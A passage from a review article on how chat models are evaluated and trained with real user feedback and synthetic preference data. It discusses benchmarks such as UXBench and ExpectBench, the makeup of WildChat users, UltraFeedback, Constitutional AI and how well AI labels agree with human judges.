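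*UXBench Pro*, the same team's follow-up (Hong, Lei and colleagues, October 2026), raises a bigger doubt. It tested reward models on 800 pairs of answers to the same prompt. In some pairs, the user had picked one of the two answers. In others, the user had asked for a second attempt, which the researchers assumed was better than the first. A reward model trained on single likes and dislikes, similar in design to UXBench's, identified the preferred answer in 52.75% of pairs, barely better than chance. A model that was trained on second attempts and reads both answers together reached 76.9%, and human annotators reached 82.7%.

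One possible explanation is that the liked and disliked answers in UX Judge come from different conversations, so a reward model can do well by learning which topics or kinds of request attract dislikes. That knowledge doesn't help it compare answers to the same prompt, and in UX Eval, every model answers the same prompts.

The test was a little unfair to the older design because ties counted as errors and some of the pairs were the same kind the better model had trained on. Also, people who ask for a second attempt don't always prefer it. Still, a scorer for UX Eval must distinguish better answers from worse ones on the same prompt, and this is the most direct test of that ability.

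The new scorer also changed the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked first on UX Eval, came last of seven models on UXBench Pro's 1,000 prompts. The other three models in both rankings (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hunyuan 3 and GPT-5.5) kept the same relative order.

Hong and colleagues offer two main defences of the original scorer. In the first, five human experts compared answers to 30 prompts where the reward model had rated one answer good and another bad. The experts preferred the answer rated good 83.3% of the time. That is encouraging, but with 30 prompts the true figure could be anywhere from about 66% to 93%, and the experts were guessing what somebody else would like.

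The second defence concerns language and culture. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the data is mostly Chinese, but note that models rank in broadly the same order on Arena-Hard, WildBench and AlpacaEval, which are mainly in English. However, they scored the answers on those benchmarks with the same reward model, so the similar rankings suggest that it is fairly consistent across languages but don't show that English-speaking users would agree with its scores.

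Users want different things, and a single scorer for everybody has to average over those differences. More data of the same kind would not fix this. UXBench Pro also addresses this problem by giving the best reward model a short profile of the user, with details such as age, schooling and how often they give feedback. The model's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 81.9%, and most of the gain came from pairs in which the better answer suited the user's preferred style.

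### ExpectBench: turning follow-ups into criteria

ExpectBench needs no reward model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, take criteria from what users wrote after seeing an answer, and a judge model checks new answers against them. WildBench's checklists, by contrast, come from models that read the request. ExpectBench works as follows:

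1. Filters select WildChat conversations of 3 to 15 turns with a fairly long first answer. They remove coding and mathematics, where correctness matters most.
2. A language model reads the first request and the follow-ups, and writes down each thing the user expected. Its instructions forbid it to repeat the request, include requests that go beyond the original one, or guess at wishes the user never expressed.
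3. The tested model sees only the first request and answers it.
4. GPT-4o scores the answer from 1 to 5 on each expectation. An answer that misses any required part of an expectation can get at most 3.
5. The scores are averaged within each conversation and then across conversations.

The benchmark has 12,000 conversations in nine languages, half for training and half for testing. They yielded 34,876 expectations, or about three per conversation.

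In one published example, a user pasted in a résumé and an advertisement for a teaching job and asked for a cover letter. The table pairs some of the user's follow-up messages with the criteria the language model wrote, both shortened. The scores are invented examples for a letter that mentions the applicant's return from China but not their feelings about coming home.

| What the user asked for later | Criterion | Score |
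|---|---|---|
| Three paragraphs | Concise, but keeps the key qualifications | 4 |
| More personality, and a witty joke | Personable, with subtle humour | 2 |
| Concrete examples from the résumé | Refers to specific experience | 5 |
| A line about just returning from China and being eager to start life at home | Mentions the return and the eagerness | 3 |
| A smoother link between China and the rest of the letter | Fits the return into the letter as a whole | 2 |
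| **Average** | | **3.2** |

The criteria in this example also lose some of the user's requests and their context. The user wanted three paragraphs, which is easy to check, but the criterion only calls for a concise letter. No criterion covers the user's repeated request, made twice, to leave out the International Baccalaureate. The last row comes from a complaint about how ChatGPT had worked China into a later draft. A new letter that doesn't mention China would lose marks twice, once for the omission and again for not integrating the mention smoothly.

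### What the first scores show

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o and five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored highest, at 2.72 out of 5, and the others scored between 2.00 and 2.69. All six models were old or small by the time the paper came out in July 2026, and the researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some short. GPT-4o also graded its own answers. For these reasons, the scores are best read as a trial of the method.

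To check the grading, four people scored 283 expectations by the same rules. GPT-4o's scores correlated closely with theirs (0.96), and agreement on the scores themselves was reasonable (kappa of 0.63). This is evidence that GPT-4o applied the criteria much as people would, but only the users could say whether the criteria describe what they wanted.

Li and colleagues also had the models predict the expectations from the first request. Even with ten guesses per request, the best model covered only about 40% of the expectations. The team took this as a sign that models fail largely because they don't identify what users want, and designed a method called LENS to address this.

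LENS adds two small components to a chat model. An observer model reads the request and produces four internal vectors meant to represent the user's expectations. A projector then converts these vectors into a form that the chat model can use. Training changes only the projector, by minimising

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(E \mid h, q)$$

where $q$ is the request, $h$ is the projector's output, $E$ is the list of expectations taken from the follow-ups, and $p$ is the probability that the chat model assigns to that list. When the chat model later answers a new request, it receives $h$ as a hint.

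LENS raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 2.17 to 2.37 and Mistral-7B's from 2.39 to 2.50. Fine-tuning the models on answers that GPT-4o had written to meet the expectations raised the scores to 2.33 and 2.44. Fine-tuning therefore achieved most of LENS's gain on Llama and about half on Mistral, although LENS leaves the chat model unchanged.

### Should an answer include what the user asks for later?

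An answer can lose points on ExpectBench for lacking something the user had not yet requested. One user asked for six countries for a fantasy game, each described under nine headings such as religion, economy and ruler. GPT-4o filled in every heading for every country. It scored 1 and 2 out of 5 because the two criteria required things that were not on the user's list, namely which countries border each other and suggestions of real civilisations as inspiration.

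Li and colleagues reply that users often have such wishes from the start without stating them, and that a helpful model would anticipate them. They consider it a strength that some criteria are personal, such as the one about returning from China. They also rely on the instruction that forbids new requests, but the fantasy example still seems to include two.

*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026), a separate study of WildChat, suggests how much a model could reasonably anticipate. Kikuta gave models conversations up to the point where the user asked for a change to a text or piece of code, and had them guess the request. The best model, gpt-6.1-sol, was right within five guesses in 47% of cases. Its success rate was 57% when the request followed from the conversation, as with shortening a text or correcting an error, but only 18% when the request brought in new information. In one such case,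 the user wanted an email to say that the team's regular Monday meeting could host a training session, and nothing earlier had mentioned the meeting.

These figures imply that about a quarter of the requests contained new information. The share in ExpectBench may differ because it uses different filters, but better models won't make such facts easy to guess. Allowing five guesses is generous even for the more predictable requests, since a model usually writes only one answer. Kikuta's best model got 28% of all requests right on its first guess.

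A fairer version of ExpectBench could give the tested model any facts the user supplied later, or drop the criteria that depend on them. It could also separate personal wishes from general ones, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did with complaints.

Judges that never see the user's feedback can easily reward an answer that still has the problem the user complained about, which is a good reason to repair the method instead of going back to them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at pairs of revised answers in which only one had fixed the user's complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging without the complaint, chose that answer in 34% of the pairs from a large model and 54% of those from a small one. The labels for these real complaints are unreliable, but the judge also made mistakes when the researchers had planted the errors themselves, choosing the corrected answer in 55% of the large model's pairs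 and 81% of the small one's.

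## Whose tasks and opinions does the data contain?

UXBench relies on users of one Chinese assistant, ExpectBench on visitors to a free chatbot, and Arena on people who came to compare models. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than one billion, and they may want quite different things than these three groups do.

### What do people ask for?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish statistics on what their users ask. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on personal accounts and used a model to sort the messages by topic. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, sorted 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia into the same topics. Anthropic (2026) sorted Claude conversations by the main thing the model produced, so the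 last column matches the others only roughly.

| Topic | ChatGPT, mid-2024 | ChatGPT, mid-2025 | WildChat in Australia, 2023–2025 | Claude, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, editing and translation | 36% | 24% | 33% | About a third (documents and other written work) |
| Advice, tutoring and ideas | 29% | 29% | 15% | 11% (guidance) |
| Information | 14% | 24% | 20% | 17% (explanations) |
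| Coding, calculation and data analysis | 12% | 5% | 9% | About a sixth (code and technical work) |

In the ChatGPT and WildChat columns, advice means help fitted to the person, such as a marathon training plan. Information means facts that are the same for everyone, such as the qualifying time for the Boston Marathon.

WildChat differs most from ChatGPT in its share of advice. A benchmark with the same mix as the Australian conversations would give advice about half the weight it has in ordinary ChatGPT use. ChatGPT's mix also changed a lot in a year, so even a representative log would soon be out of date.

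The share for coding depends heavily on the product and the definition. Programming alone made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages and 6.1% of the Australian conversations. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) matched 35% of Claude.ai conversations to tasks from computing and mathematical jobs. That is about twice the share in the table, probably in large part because the table counts outputs. Someone who asks why a program crashes has a computing task but may get an explanation rather than code. The table also leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues the ChatGPT statistics, omits business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI says it probably understates technical use.

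Studies of Arena categorize prompts differently, but coding is prominent there too. The tools a platform offers also affect what people ask. *Search Arena* (2025) collected about 24,000 conversations with models that could search the web. Its prompts were on average a tenth as long as WildChat's, and its users more often wanted current information.

### Is WildChat serious or casual?

Ma and colleagues classified 61% of the Australian conversations as work, compared with 37% in OpenAI's data. But they describe work as including academic and "productivity-oriented" activity, while OpenAI's classifier asks whether a message is likely to be part of somebody's work or employment. The share also varies widely by country. Using the same procedure, Ma and colleagues classified 41% of WildChat conversations from the United Kingdom as work, and 84% of those from China.

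The types of request differed more clearly. Users asked the model to produce something, such as text or code, in 75% of the Australian conversations, compared with 40% in OpenAI's data. They asked for information or advice in only 14%, compared with 42%.

Anthropic found that WildChat was more casual and creative than Claude's traffic. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside research groups wrote questions for a model to answer about Claude conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat because they could read those conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data. A benchmark or feedback detector developed on WildChat could fail in the same way when a company applies it to its own users.

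In the Australian data, greetings, chat, role play and personal reflection mostly stayed below 10% of conversations through 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that people were broadening their use of ChatGPT. But a few heavy users or automated programs may account for much of the rise, since conversations labelled as greetings and chitchat averaged barely more than one turn. About 3% of the conversations were in Yoruba and 11% in Persian, which seems high for Australia. Some of these users may have connected through Australian servers from other countries.

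### Who gets counted?

The data depends first on who chooses to use the site that collects it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that WildChat has more heavy users than a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot users. When Hicke and Tomlinson cleaned the latest version of WildChat, they removed 3,099 scrambled IP addresses and the 677,000 conversations linked to them, more than 200 per address. A count of conversations can therefore largely reflect the habits of a few people or programs.

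Feedback data is also selected by who reacts to an answer, which depends on the task. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to look for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. Among clear reactions, good ones outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one for self-expression, but by only 2.7 to one for technical help and 1.7 to one for images and other media. A dataset of complaints will therefore contain a larger share of technical and image requests than ordinary use does.

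OpenAI's classifier found more than four good reactions for every bad one in July 2025, whereas Jin and colleagues found about 20 times as many retries with feedback as messages of praise in WildChat. The two studies differ in their models, users and definitions. For example, the WildChat study counts a user who adds a detail to a request as giving feedback, but OpenAI's classifier may not count that user as dissatisfied. OpenAI has not published the classifier's instructions, so outsiders can't check how much of the gap comes from the definitions.

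Researchers' filters then remove more people. Many projects keep only English, which would drop 39% of the Australian conversations. For their training data, Jin and colleagues kept only users with a long enough history and meaningful feedback, which excluded one-time users. Hong and colleagues removed sexual, violent and other harmful conversations from UXBench. That is reasonable for a public benchmark, but it means UXBench can't show how users react when a model refuses such a request.

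### When the mix of users changes the winner

These selections matter most when groups of users want different things. Jin and colleagues had a model summarise what 5,000 WildChat users seemed to prefer. About 50% wanted full, informative answers, 36% wanted concise ones, and the rest showed no clear preference. Users differed much less on tone, with 85% preferring serious answers and 5% preferring casual ones.

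In an invented example, two models, Brief and Thorough, compete for votes. People with a job to finish prefer Brief's answer 70% of the time, and hobbyists prefer it 40% of the time.

| Where the votes come from | People with a job to finish | Hobbyists | Brief's win rate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A site for testing models | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46% | Thorough |
| An office assistant | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58% | Brief |

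On Arena's scale, Brief goes from 28 points behind to 56 points ahead, even though the answers are the same and nobody has changed their mind. Brief wins whenever people with a job to finish make up more than a third of voters. Collecting more votes on the testing site would only make the 46% figure more precise.

The office could correct for the difference by giving each vote from a person with a job to finish a weight of 3 and each hobbyist's vote a weight of 0.5. This requires knowing which group each voter belongs to, and WildChat has no such labels. Weighting also cannot add votes from groups that never visited. Even the correct winner would disappoint many people, because 40% of the office's users are hobbyists who usually prefer Thorough.

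### Recruiting people on purpose

Two projects selected their participants instead of relying on whoever turned up. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples meant to match the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chat model, then held conversations on topics of their choice, on their values and on controversial issues. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale and continued with their favourite. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and links each conversation to the participant's profile.

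People from different backgrounds tended to raise somewhat different topics, and the models' ranking changed with the group rating them. The overall ranking also differed from Chatbot Arena's. These results support the point of the invented example, but they don't show how large the effect would be in ordinary use, because PRISM asked for conversations about values and controversies, where disagreement is most likely. Almost all of the conversations were in English. PRISM also averaged only 20 people per country, and fewer outside the two large samples, which is too few to show much about most individual countries.

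Community Alignment addresses a different problem: people can only choose among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 models did. If a user with traditional views gets two answers that both reflect secular ones, their vote can't show which views they prefer. Taking several answers from the same model or from different ones often did not help, because the answers were too similar.

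To fix this, the researchers prompted a model to write a set of answers that deliberately express different values. Training methods then learned the differences between people's preferences much better. The team used this approach to collect almost 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 people in the five countries. Paid participants still aren't working on real tasks of their own, so this data is better for studying disagreement about values than for finding out whether an answer helped with a real task, such as writing to a landlord. Complaints in chat logs have one advantage over these comparisons, because users can ask for something that no model offered.

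Recruiting by country, age or sex misses some differences that matter. Jin and colleagues found that some users wanted step-by-step answers for mathematics but quick conclusions for everyday advice, so the same person can belong to different groups on different tasks.

### What consent and privacy leave out

People put personal details into chats even when the task does not seem personal. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found identifying information in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the code-editing requests it examined in WildChat. Some users had pasted whole emails or documents. Software can remove names and phone numbers, but the study found sensitive material that such tools miss, including details of people's sex lives and drug use. Removing every such conversation would make the logs safer to publish, but less representative of real use.

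Consent rules also determine whose conversations a company can learn from. WildChat and UXBench are opt-in, so they contain only conversations from people who agreed to share them. OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Anthropic introduced a similar choice for personal accounts in 2025, with permission on by default. Neither company trains on business customers' conversations by default. An opt-out rule probably produces a broader sample than an opt-in one, but it still misses the most cautious users and much confidential work.

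The usage statistics also have gaps. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who had opted out of training, said they were under 18, or had no account, along with deleted conversations. Among adults who gave their age, 18- to 25-year-olds sent 46% of the messages. The study is still a much better guide to ordinary ChatGPT use than WildChat is.

Companies publish very little of the underlying text. *Grounding AI Policy*, a 2024 report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, says they withhold information about use partly to protect users' privacy and partly to keep it from competitors. OpenAI (2026) releases only aggregate figures, with random noise added to prevent anyone from identifying individuals. In Anthropic's pilot, outside researchers designed their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations but saw only categories and percentages. They could publish findings Anthropic disliked,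 but the privacy reviews made the work slow and expensive.

CDT recommends larger programmes for sharing data with researchers, and tools that let users donate their own conversations. Donation would give researchers the actual text, although it would again over-represent people willing to share. Researchers can use the companies' percentages to choose and weight a benchmark's tasks, but they still need prompts to build it, and answers and reactions for training.

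## How do language models produce preference data without users?

Many developers make preference pairs without users. They collect prompts, sample several answers to each, have a model score the answers, and turn the scores into pairs. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the best-known example of such a dataset, *UltraFeedback*, because open-source researchers could not afford enough human feedback.

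### One prompt through UltraFeedback

1. **Prompts.** Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. Models wrote 10,000 others (UltraChat) and rewrote 10,000 more to make them harder (Evol-Instruct). The rest came from FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks, and from TruthfulQA and FalseQA, two sets of questions that invite false answers.
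2. **Answers.** For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from the small Pythia-12B to GPT-4. Each model also received a randomly chosen instruction, such as to admit uncertainty, which made the answers more varied.
3. **Scores.** GPT-4 read the four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. Honesty here means expressing the right amount of uncertainty.
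4. **Pairs.** Four answers make six possible pairs. The dataset has 340,025 pairs out of a possible 383,802, presumably because the others were ties.

A little under a third of the prompts came from real users. One user asked for the "general consensus best time to take vitamin D supplements". In the table, GPT-4 gave the instruction-following scores, and the other three columns are invented to complete the example.

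| Model | Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | Two sentences: morning or afternoon, ask a professional | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4 | Two short paragraphs: with a fatty meal, perhaps in the morning | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 |
| Llama-2-70B | A greeting, four numbered tips and some warnings | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
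| UltraLM-13B | Three paragraphs: morning or early afternoon, with notes on doses | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |

To form a pair for DPO, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) chooses the answer with the highest mean score and rejects one of the other three at random. Random choice gives more variety and makes the training task harder than always rejecting the worst answer would. Here Llama's answer would be chosen, and the rejected answer could be GPT-4's, which scored almost as well.

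GPT-4 marked down Falcon's answer and its own for lacking detail. That may be right, but a user who types a one-line prompt may want an equally short answer. In a chat log, the user's next message might have shown whether they wanted more detail.

Tunstall and colleagues used these pairs to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, in a few hours without human labels. It scored 7.34 on MT-bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model ten times larger that Meta trained on human preferences. But GPT-4 graded both the training data and the MT-bench answers, so the score partly measures how well Zephyr learned GPT-4's preferences. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training on UltraFeedback as distillation (copying more capable models) rather than learning from human feedback.

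### Written principles as labels

UltraFeedback's ratings depend on how GPT-4 interprets a general scoring guide. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had already tried more explicit criteria in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness and had models apply them in two stages.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to elicit a harmful answer, for example by asking for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The model criticises its answer according to a randomly drawn principle, then rewrites it. After four rounds of criticism and rewriting, SFT trains a new model on the rewritten answers.

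The second stage produces the preference labels. The new model writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model reads them as options A and B, together with one principle. One principle favours what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label comes from the probabilities that the feedback model gives to the two options:

$$\text{label for A} = \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

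If $P(A)$ is 0.6 and $P(B)$ is 0.2, the label is 0.75, a moderate preference for A. Graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 every time, so the team limited those labels to between 0.4 and 0.6.

This stage produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by paid workers, so people still judged helpfulness.

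Other workers found the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities, but their instructions favoured the new model. The team told them to prefer an answer that explains a refusal to one that evades the question. The workers who supplied the older labels had often rewarded evasion, so the model trained on those labels had learned a different standard.

The mismatch also shows the main advantage of written principles, which is that a developer who changes the standard can edit a few sentences and relabel everything without hiring people to do it. But training can still overexploit the reward model. With too much training, the chat model became harsh or added stock phrases to its answers, such as telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

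### Where do model-written prompts come from?

A model wrote about three-quarters of the harmful prompts in that project. The usual way to generate prompts with a model is Self-Instruct, which shows the model example tasks and asks for more. Alpaca, an early dataset of this kind, has 52,000 instructions generated from 175 seed tasks.

Magpie generates user prompts without any example prompts. Chat models are trained on transcripts in which special markers show whose turn it is, so a model given only the marker that opens the user's turn continues with something a user might plausibly write. Models then answer these prompts, and the answers' scores determine the preference pairs.

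Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, argue that existing methods produce too narrow a range of prompts, because they depend on a few seeds or a limited source such as Wikipedia. Their own dataset, SynthQuestions, uses both real prompts and web pages:

1. They collect 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and reduce them to 690,000 distinct opening requests.
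2. A Llama model scores these on Arena-Hard's seven criteria. The 29,000 requests with full marks become the seeds.
3. A web search finds a page related to each seed, and the model imagines who might have asked the question and why.
4. A smaller Llama model sees some of these examples along with a new web page. It invents a person, a motive and a request to go with the page.
5. A final filter removes requests that score below 3 out of 7 and keeps the best ones in each topic, which leaves a million.

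For instance, a page about thyroid biopsies led to an imaginary medical researcher who asks how to design a test for several mutations at once.

SynthQuestions was more varied than the other synthetic datasets compared, by standard measures. A Llama-3-8B model trained on it scored 15.4 on Arena-Hard, while the same model trained on GenQA, a synthetic dataset ten times larger, scored 3.0. Meta's chat version of the model scored 20.6. Arena-Hard favours SynthQuestions because Zhu and colleagues selected their prompts using its criteria, although they removed seeds that resembled its questions. Like Arena-Hard, their filter is biased against short, simple requests. One of the seven "human" sources is UltraChat, which a model wrote.

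### Newer recipes and the model's own answers

UltraFeedback's preference pairs contain answers from other models. A model trained on these answers learns little about its own mistakes if it would never write anything like them. Newer recipes therefore include on-policy answers, which are written by the model being trained.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, updates UltraFeedback's pool of models and adds answers from its own SFT model. For some prompts, one answer comes from that model and the others from the pool. GPT-4o then rates the answers on the same four aspects used in UltraFeedback. In a method called Self-Rewarding, a model instead judges its own answers, trains on the resulting pairs with DPO and repeats the process.

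*BridgeAlign* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with web documents on the humanities and social sciences. For each document, a Qwen model writes an instruction that the document could have answered, then writes its own response to that instruction. *BridgeAlign* then uses a rubric to choose the better of the document and Qwen's response.

These pairs were often too easy to tell apart, so Peng and colleagues added a step in which Qwen rewrites the better text with slightly less emotion, depth or originality. This weaker version becomes the rejected answer, so the model trained on the pairs has to learn finer differences.

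Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a 2025 chat model, on several older datasets. Its average over 17 benchmarks rose from 60.7 to 61.4 with UltraFeedback, 61.7 with human-written stories and 62.4 with SynthQuestions. BridgeAlign raised the average the most. The gains from the older datasets are small, possibly because Qwen3-8B had already had extensive preference training.

### How often do model labels match people's?

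Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs and compared their choices with GPT-4's. Several recent studies repeat this kind of test with newer models and different tasks. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) covers written arguments, with 288 participants. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) uses questions about engineering and cooking and GPT-5-nano as the judge. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares GPT-5-Thinking with experts, and *DSArena* (2026) compares three judge models with human votes on reports by data-analysis agents.

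| Study | Model agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 59.7% with one person, 68.6% with the majority | 55–58% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 72.0% with the majority | 56.0% |
| *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* | 62–80% | 69% (engineering), 77% (cooking) |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* | 75.3% with the majority | – |
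| *DSArena* | About two-thirds | – |

The rows are not directly comparable. For example, Cui and colleagues counted ties as a third option, so random choices would agree only a third of the time.

Models seem to do better than people in two of these studies, but this is partly because the studies compare them with a majority. Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A on every pair. Two people chosen at random will agree 58% of the time. A judge that always picks A will match the majority of three people 78% of the time, even though it is always wrong about the 30% who prefer the other answer.

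High agreement can also reflect an easy test. Peng and colleagues report that Qwen's ratings matched the human majority in 86% of cases and GPT-4.1's in 91%, but the texts varied in quality by design. Raw percentages also include agreement by chance. In the study with experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority almost as often as GPT-5-Thinking (73.9%), but its kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.27, compared with 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking.

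When people and models disagree, they may be favoring different qualities. In *DSArena*, people chose the report with more pages 69% of the time, compared with 58% for the model judges. The rankings of 12 agents based on these two sets of choices matched only loosely.

The people in most of these studies were also judging answers to someone else's question. Predicting how the person who asked would react is a different task. When judge models were tested on real likes and dislikes in UXBench, they missed many of the dislikes.

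### AI feedback against human feedback

Developers care less about agreement than about whether the labels train a good model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took three existing sets of answer pairs labeled by paid annotators and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, relabel them, showing it each pair in both orders. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, used each one to train a small PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning, and asked people to judge the results.

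| Result | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people had no clear preference between the two trained models on summaries or helpful replies. Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant.

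The AI labels were less accurate, though. On helpful replies, the reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices 76% of the time, compared with 68% for the one trained on AI labels. The final models were still about equally good, so a labeller's agreement with people is an imperfect guide to how useful its labels will be. But agreement can still matter. When Lee and colleagues used better instructions to raise the labeller's agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 78.0%, people preferred the newly trained model's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length.

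This is good evidence that a model can replace hired annotators on those tasks. It is much weaker evidence that a model can replace users, because neither set of labels came from the person who asked the question.

### What does a label cost?

Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling one pair of summaries cost $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a person. The GPT-4 estimate uses 2023 prices and covers reading each pair twice. The human estimate excludes the cost of training and supervision.

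For BridgeAlign, Peng and colleagues used 2,400 hours of GPU time for the whole process of turning 30 million documents into 210,000 pairs. Each pair took about 41 seconds of GPU time, which would cost about two cents at $2 an hour. Recording a user's thumbs down costs almost nothing, but only a company with users can collect that feedback.

Developers can also generate synthetic data on subjects that their users seldom raise. BridgeAlign, for example, covers 14 fields in the humanities and social sciences. Using fully synthetic prompts avoids publishing people's private conversations. UltraFeedback and SynthQuestions offer less protection, because UltraFeedback contains real users' prompts and SynthQuestions uses them as examples.

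### What does the labeller pass on?

Preference labels pass the labeller's values on to the model trained on them. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the original choice 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but one trained to judge safety agreed only 45.2%. UltraFeedback's pairs therefore seem to favour helpfulness when it conflicts with safety. However, many ordinary prompts raise no safety issue, and a safety score on those may be little better than noise.

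The labeller's standards affect the data, as a published example shows. One prompt asks for a paragraph about "your personal experience of being on stage". According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page, a model that invented racing nerves and bright lights scored 5, while one that first explained that it had no such experiences scored 3. Another labeller could reasonably have reversed those scores.

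Judge models' bias towards their own answers can also get into training data. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that researchers have linked this bias to how familiar the text is to the judge. Peng and colleagues noticed the same problem in their pipeline, where Qwen rated some texts that it had written.

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave its own answers the highest average score, 4.50, but it was also probably the strongest model in the pool. The 4.48 it gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, is more suspicious, because on MT-bench GPT-4 scored itself more than one point out of ten higher than GPT-3.5. The near tie in UltraFeedback could be due to favouritism towards OpenAI's style or to easier prompts, on which both models did well.

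More labels from the same model don't remove such biases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, treats AI labels as a plentiful but biased substitute for human ones and notes that many systems therefore keep some human supervision.

### How much human data is worth adding?

Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three human-labeled datasets. Adding the human-labeled data raised average accuracy on four tests of human preferences from 66.8% to 71.0%. Almost all of the gain came on the three tests drawn from the same sources as the added data. On the fourth, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

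Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use a small amount of human data to train the labeller. A tiny model with at most half a billion parameters learns from 20% or 30% of the human labels, then labels the remaining pairs. Each pair counts in training according to the labeller's confidence:

$$\text{weight} = 2q - 1$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the labeller assigns to the answer it prefers. A pair with a $q$ of 0.9 has a weight of 0.8, and one with a $q$ of 0.55 has a weight of 0.1.

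Models trained this way beat models trained on the full set of human labels, though Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used a reward model to score the results. The gain may arise because the weights reduce the influence of pairs that people labeled inconsistently. Some of that inconsistency is error, but some is real disagreement about what makes a good answer, which this method would also suppress.

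Adding more untrained judge models is a poor substitute for human labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chat models' answers, found that the combined votes of eight judge models matched people's preferences less well than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human choices.

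## Can model-written prompts and simulated users replace real ones in a test?

Developers can generate tests without users, just as they generate training data. One model writes the prompts, and another can play the customer in a conversation. Like synthetic training data, these tests are cheap, but they are much less reliable than real user data for estimating how often something will happen with real people.

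### How do model-written prompts differ from users'?

Real requests are shorter and rougher than model-written ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared three sets of 1,000 model-written queries with 1,000 queries from the logs of a Danish service that looks up documents before answering.

| | Real users | GPT-5.2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, keywords | GPT-3.5 Turbo, conversational questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
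| Average length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| One word | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Two or three words | 18.5% | 0.2% | 10.9% | 0.6% |
| Four to seven words | 42.2% | 4.3% | 57.9% | 8.5% |

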